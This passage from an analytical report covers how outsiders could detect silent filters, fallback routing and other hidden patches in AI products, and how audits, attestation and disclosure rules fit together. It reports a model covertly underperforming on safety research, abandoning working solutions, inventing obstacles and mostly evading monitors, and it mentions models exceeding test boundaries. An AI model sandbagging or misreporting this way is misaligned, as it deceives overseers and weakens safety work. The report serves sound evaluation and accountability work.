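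A tester who doesn't know which subject the patch targets has to try many. With 20 subjects and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter threshold can bring the overall risk back to about 5%, but each subject then needs about 740 requests of each kind, or nearly 30,000 in total. This total assumes the patch always acts on one of the 20 subjects. The test would miss a patch on any other subject.

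The comparison questions also have to be equally hard, which the tester can check by giving both sets to other models. Alternatively, the tester can keep the task the same and change only its apparent purpose.

The ChatGPT name filter that 404 Media reported on was narrower than these examples, but users found it without statistics because anyone could see the error and repeat it. If the filter had silently made answers about David Mayer a little less accurate, finding it would have taken somebody who knew a lot about him.

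### When the model itself holds back

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead a tester about the cause of a difference in performance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without telling the user. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as work to make AI more capable.

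OpenAI found that this gap came from the model's own behaviour, but an outsider who saw it might reasonably suspect a silent patch, because a classifier that recognised safety research and weakened the answers could produce the same scores. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had essentially no gap. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring programs mostly missed the behaviour.

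Outsiders could use the same matched design. They would need about 490 graded items under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%, and more if several items belong to the same task, because those results are not independent. Such a fall would be good evidence that the stated purpose affects the work, but it could not show whether the cause was in the model's weights or in a patch. Developers can tell which by testing versions of the model from different stages of training, as OpenAI could, or by switching off everything around the model.

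The distinction matters to anyone who builds on the model, because a behavior in the weights can appear wherever the developer uses the model, including in its safety research.

### What inside access could prove

The most direct test is to run the same requests with the patches on and off. If GPT-6 Astra's gap remained with every patch off, the cause would be in the weights. If the gap disappeared, a patch would be responsible, and the difference between the two runs would measure the patch's effect. Comparing the two results for each question also usually takes fewer requests than comparing two unrelated groups.

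This requires some trust that the company has switched off every patch, including any that the tester doesn't know about, and that the patched copy is the one customers use. Access to the source code and logs of live requests would help the tester check both. The tester could also get the trigger rate directly from the logs, without searching through 10,000 answers.

Cryptography could in principle replace some of that trust. The company would attach a mathematical proof to each answer, showing that a particular model had produced it. Gao and colleagues explain why this was impractical in 2024. In one earlier experiment, a proof for a single prediction took 41 minutes, using an image-recognition model far smaller than the models behind chatbots. Mei and colleagues cite newer methods for checking a model's computations, but those also need the company's cooperation.

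In another approach, hardware attestation, the processor running the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program or the weights, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. An outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the hash with the one for the approved version. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers recommended trusted hardware when a company diverts only a small share of requests, because sampling is so slow to detect the diversion.

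Attestation would work well against a patch that acts on 0.03% of requests, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for it to act. The auditor would read the whole program, check that it has no hidden rules and publish its hash. If a user's app then checks that hash and encrypts the request so that only the approved program can read it, no software along the way can read the question or rewrite the answer unnoticed. Any patch on the server would have to be in the program or the weights that the auditor approved.

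The hash shows which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. If the approved code contains a classifier that weakens answers about chip design, attestation will confirm that this code is running. Somebody still has to read and understand the code, and a steering vector stored in a file of numbers may be hard to interpret even after careful reading. The auditor also has to approve every update, and users have to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machines.

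Attestation covers only what happens on the attested machine. If the program sends part of a task elsewhere, for example to another company's model or to a person, the signature doesn't identify who or what does that part. At Nate, attestation could have identified the software that received an order for shoes, but not the worker in the Philippines who bought them.

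## What developers and evaluators should disclose

Outsiders can rarely find a well-hidden patch, so they depend on what the developer tells them. A programmer waiting for an answer, a hospital comparing chatbots and a laboratory testing for dangerous abilities need different facts about the same filter. Some of those facts would also help an attacker much more than others.

### Users, the public and evaluators

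When a patch acts, the user needs to know that it has acted and which model or person produced the answer. A security engineer who sees that an older model took over can try another tool or report a false alarm. Anthropic kept one of Fable 5's safeguards silent because attackers would see the notice too. An attacker who sees that an older model answered learns only that the attempt failed. Given a category such as "bio", the attacker can also guess what to reword, and given a numerical score from the classifier, could check whether each new wording was getting closer. A developer can withhold the score and still tell users that a patch acted and which model or person answered.

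Buyers, journalists and academic testers rely on public documents. If a developer publishes a list of its patches, with the subjects each one covers, what it does and how often it takes effect, a biology laboratory can see before buying that the product may not suit it. Testers can also focus their questions on the listed subjects, which makes a rare patch far easier to detect.

Publishing a list of the subjects a product's filters cover carries fairly little risk. Rivals could copy the approach, but somebody planning a biological attack probably already assumes that a filter covers the subject. Publishing a classifier's threshold or training examples would be much riskier, because an attacker could build a copy and practise on it.

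An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement can see those details, and can sometimes test the product with its filters off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks. A leak could show attackers how to get round the filters, a malicious evaluator could misuse an unprotected model, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry trade secrets between them. The developer's staff must also spend time arranging and supervising the access.

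In August OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of the test. OpenAI attributed them to the tests' configuration and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. The incidents are a good reason for care when outsiders run powerful models, but a weak reason to keep filters secret, because telling an evaluator which filters a product contains doesn't create the same risk.

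### What current guidance asks for

Most public guidance is advice to evaluators about their reports or to developers about working with evaluators. *Best Practice* (July 2026) is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series of posts by members of the same network. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives one developer's view, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among a group of leading AI companies.

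| Guidance | Filters | Routing and fallback | People who help produce answers | Configuration tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network | State whether safeguards are on or off, and why | Silent | Silent | Model version, provider, serving details and settings |
| ISED | No specific request | Silent | Silent | Version, settings and system prompts |
| OpenAI | State which safeguards were present and how many items refusals affected | Silent | Silent | Model, reasoning setting, tools, surrounding software and safeguards |
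| Frontier Model Forum | Representative safeguards for attack tests, perhaps fewer for capability tests | Silent | Silent | A representative version of the model |

For a product like Fable 5.1, evaluators should report whether they counted fallback answers as well as whether safeguards were on. Its SRE Bench score more than doubled when Vals AI counted fallback answers, with safeguards on in both cases. An evaluator could follow the international network's advice on safeguards exactly, and readers still couldn't tell which of the two scores was reported. The network's document also mostly leaves tests of agents and of safeguards to other guidance, although classifiers can greatly affect the results of both.

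The network does warn that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, and advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores. This comparison could expose a reseller's fault, but not a developer's own silent patch if the published scores came from the same patched product. If the scores came from a version without safeguards, such as Mythos 5, a difference might only reflect filters that were already public knowledge.

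OpenAI comes closest to asking for a trigger rate, because it wants reports to explain whether refusals affected the results and on how many items. That count can combine the model's refusals with a classifier's blocks, and it could miss a question that a fallback model answered, since the tester still got an answer. OpenAI also makes its list of details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" without saying who decides what qualifies. A developer could use this exception to omit an entire safeguard from a report.

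ISED is more precise about what evaluators should withhold. Its main examples are dangerous test material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on. Otherwise it favours openness, though it would give the developer and trusted bodies such as governments more detail than the public. None of those examples would justify hiding the existence of a filter. But evaluators can report only what they know, so this advice doesn't help when a developer hasn't told them about a patch.

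The Frontier Model Forum takes nearly the opposite position on access and recommends that developers provide "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, and an evaluator testing a cyber filter rarely needs the company's training data. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and it may fail to mention a patch because nobody at the company realised it could affect the test.

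AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and recommends sharing system prompts, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. An evaluator could reasonably argue that this covers any patch that changes the result, but would first have to know that the patch existed.

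### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators who test for dangerous abilities. They connect these to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code leaves the practical meaning of "appropriate" open, but refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each:

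| | AL1 (best practice) | AL2 (state of the art) | AL3 (more innovative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Switch them on and off, and learn how they work and perform | Also see how they respond to each prompt and answer | Also inspect them separately and learn their thresholds |
| Surrounding software | System prompt, tools and permissions | Also sampling settings and connections to data | Also the full design of the software that runs an agent |
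| Model | Helpful-only version, earlier versions and written reasoning | Also further training and the probabilities of its words | Also the values inside the network |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The case for making AL1 the minimum rests partly on two of the Code's provisions. One requires that evaluators have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards when they monitor a model after its release, and the other requires them to assess how well the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues infer from these that evaluators also need such versions for a full risk assessment. The inference is reasonable, but they accept that people can read the Code differently.

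Practice has often fallen short of the proposal. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a week or less. That was long enough to run existing tests, but they would have struggled to design new ones or investigate a strange result. But OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers classifier scores and details of how their safeguards work, which goes beyond AL1.

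### Levels of assurance

Access gives an evaluator the opportunity to find something, but doesn't establish how far readers should trust the conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which also depend on how long the auditors work and how much they take the company's word for. Their cost estimates are rough:

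| Level | Length and cost | Access that could reveal a patch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Removal of all safeguards, staff interviews and a check that the tested model is the deployed one | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
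| AAL-3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, plus relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Neither paper rates particular patches, but the access at each level suggests when an evaluator would find one. If the developer lists a classifier, an evaluator at AL1 or AAL-1 can run the same questions with it on and off. This measures the effect of classifiers the developer lets the evaluator switch off, but an undisclosed rule might stay on in both runs.

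An AAL-2 auditor would probably find a patch that the company had carelessly failed to mention. For example, ChatGPT's name filter worked in the app but not the API, so an evaluator could miss a rule like it even with excellent API access. An AAL-2 auditor could ask the product team what stops an answer and compare the reply with the list of safeguards.

Audits below AAL-3 would probably miss deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-2 auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. These auditors do check statistically that they have the deployed model, but a patch that acts on 0.03% of requests could easily escape this check, as it could in outside audits of APIs. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system and read internal messages about safety. At Nate, for example, an auditor would have learned more from messages like the one describing the automation rate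 as "essentially zero" than from any number of test purchases.

AL3 is less reliable than AAL-3 for this purpose, despite the similar name. An evaluator who can see the values inside a network might notice a steering vector, but only if the developer provides the copy that customers use. If the developer provides a copy without the vector, the evaluator has no way to find it.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be achievable by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The audits they recommended for the near future are therefore much better at finding negligence than deception.

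Outside audits are also becoming a legal requirement. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that the governor signed in July. From January 2028, it will require companies that develop the most advanced AI and have over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed a set of rules, so auditors might not treat a silent patch as a fault unless a rule prohibited it or required the company to disclose it.

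### A promise about the whole product

The research organisation Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes two rules that companies could adopt voluntarily. They could pledge not to use undisclosed patches that change or weaken answers only under certain conditions. They could also extend the promises they make about their models to their finished products.

The dispute over Fable 5 prompted both proposals. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. Under this constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear how it is falling short. Forethought argues that the silent safeguard plausibly contradicted this, because software around the model would have weakened answers that the model was trained to give honestly.

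Forethought worries more that companies could use the same methods for other purposes. A product could be made less impartial only when a classifier detected a politically sensitive question, or only for members of one party. It could even treat a single person differently. Governments might pressure companies to do this, as they have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. These cases are hypothetical but technically realistic, since Anthropic had been ready to use such methods to weaken help with AI development.

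A pledge against "undisclosed" patches would not, by itself, have ruled out the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic had described it in the system card. To prevent this, Forethought wants the pledge to require prominent disclosure. A company would still have to decide what counts as prominent. A sentence in the launch post and a notice in the app's settings would be prominent by any sensible standard, unlike a paragraph deep in a system card.

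For the second proposal, a company could state that its existing model specification, a document like Claude's constitution, applies equally to every product, or it could write a separate "system spec" that describes how the model, filters and other software behave together. In such a document, the company might promise that the product will always tell users when it gives them less help than the model could. Evaluators could test that promise by giving the product matched tasks that differ only in subject or stated purpose. Any unexplained drop in quality would be a reason to ask the company for its logs.

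These promises would also give employees a public standard to cite. Forethought thinks it should be as reasonable to report a hidden patch as to report a violation of the model specification. One engineer who has seen the code can reveal a patch that outsiders might need a million requests to detect. But only employees who know about a patch can report it, and a company can restrict that knowledge to a few people.

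Forethought admits that such pledges would give rather weak protection, and expects independent verification to replace them. That seems right, because a dishonest company risks very little by making a pledge that nobody can check yet. A pledge does, however, make an honest company less likely to drift into secrecy through a series of small patches.

### Whether telling evaluators in confidence is enough

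Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many safety details have to stay secret and take expertise to interpret. The public could rely on an auditor who had inspected a filter's thresholds, tried to beat it and published a conclusion, just as investors rely on an accountant's opinion without reading every invoice. Such an auditor would learn far more about a silent safeguard than users would from notices. Someone who thinks silence makes a safeguard harder to beat could add that an audit checks the company without giving attackers feedback. Brundage and colleagues don't go that far, and they want auditors to publish at least a summary.

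However, a confidential audit does little to help people who receive weakened answers. Suppose an auditor confirms that a silent safeguard affects only 0.03% of traffic, all of it about training language models. That should reassure most users, but a university that tests the product on AI research will still publish a score that is too low, and the auditor may have signed an agreement not to explain why. If the safeguard affects a hospital's security work, the hospital needs to know before next year's audit summary.

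Auditors may also lack independence. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may expect future work to depend on favourable findings, even if their present fee doesn't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer is less able to restrict access after a worrying discovery. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes and records. The public often can't tell whether a contract contains such protections. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which compares evaluation projects, relies on outward signs of access and independence because the contract terms were not public.

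Confidentiality can also protect evaluators from developers. MINT Research describes a pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, the auditing organisation that Brundage leads, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such an arrangement might have persuaded the ARC Prize Foundation to run its private puzzles on Fable 5. But the test environment also has to include the public product's filters and routing, or the evaluation will measure a different system from the one the public uses.

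The two sides disagree less about disclosing the details of a filter than about whether users should know when it acts. Developers should share thresholds and attack methods with evaluators but not publish them, since publication would help attackers and hardly anyone else. They should publicly disclose that a patch exists, what subject it covers and its general effect, because outsiders can't interpret a score without this information. Confidential disclosure is a good way to check whether a company's public statements are true, but it should not replace them.

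Delayed notice might reduce the remaining disagreement over silent patches. After a test run, a developer could tell registered testers which of their requests the patch had affected, so they could report those results separately. An attacker might pose as a university to get the same information, so the developer would have to vet the testers. Ordinary users would still not know when the patch had affected their work.

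### A reporting template

UK AISI lists how flexible report templates should be as an open question, because evaluations vary so much. The template below combines the guidance above with the practices of earlier testers. In its imaginary example, a university gives 400 chemistry questions to Alder 2, a model that people use through a web app. A classifier sends 60 of the questions to an older model, Alder 1. Alder 2 gets 289 of the remaining 340 right, and Alder 1 gets 33 of its 60 right.

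| Field | Entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Product surface | Alder web app on the standard paid plan, bought from the developer | The international network's request for the provider and serving details |
| Date | October 12–14, 2026. The result lapses if the developer changes the model, system prompt or filters | Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to expire when their assumptions fail |
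| Model version | Alder 2.1, with Alder 1.4 as the fallback | ISED, extended to the fallback model |
| Known patches | A system prompt, text unpublished; a chemistry classifier with a visible notice and fallback. No silent patch known, but none ruled out | OpenAI for safeguards, Forethought for other conditional changes |
| Trigger rate | 60 of 400 questions, or 15% | OpenAI's count of refusals, extended to fallbacks |
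| Treatment of blocked items | 80.5% with fallback answers counted; 72.3% with flagged questions marked wrong | Vals AI's practice of publishing both scores |
| Human involvement | The developer states that nobody writes or edits answers. The university could not check this | The Presto case, since the guidance in the earlier table leaves this out |
| Access granted | An ordinary account, which is below AL1. No filter switches, logs or system prompt | Charnock and colleagues |
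| Ties to the developer | None. The university paid for its account | ISED |
| Claim supported | On these dates, people who asked this app similar questions would get a correct answer about 80.5% of the time, give or take 3.9 points | OpenAI for stating the claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues for limiting it to one configuration |

With AL1 access, the university could switch off the classifier and give the 60 flagged questions to Alder 2 itself. If the model got 48 of them right, its total would be 337 out of 400, or about 84%. The university could then add a model-level claim that Alder 2 scores about 84% on this test with the classifier off and the system prompt in place. It would have to update the entries for access and known patches, but "none ruled out" would stay, because switching off one classifier doesn't rule out other patches.
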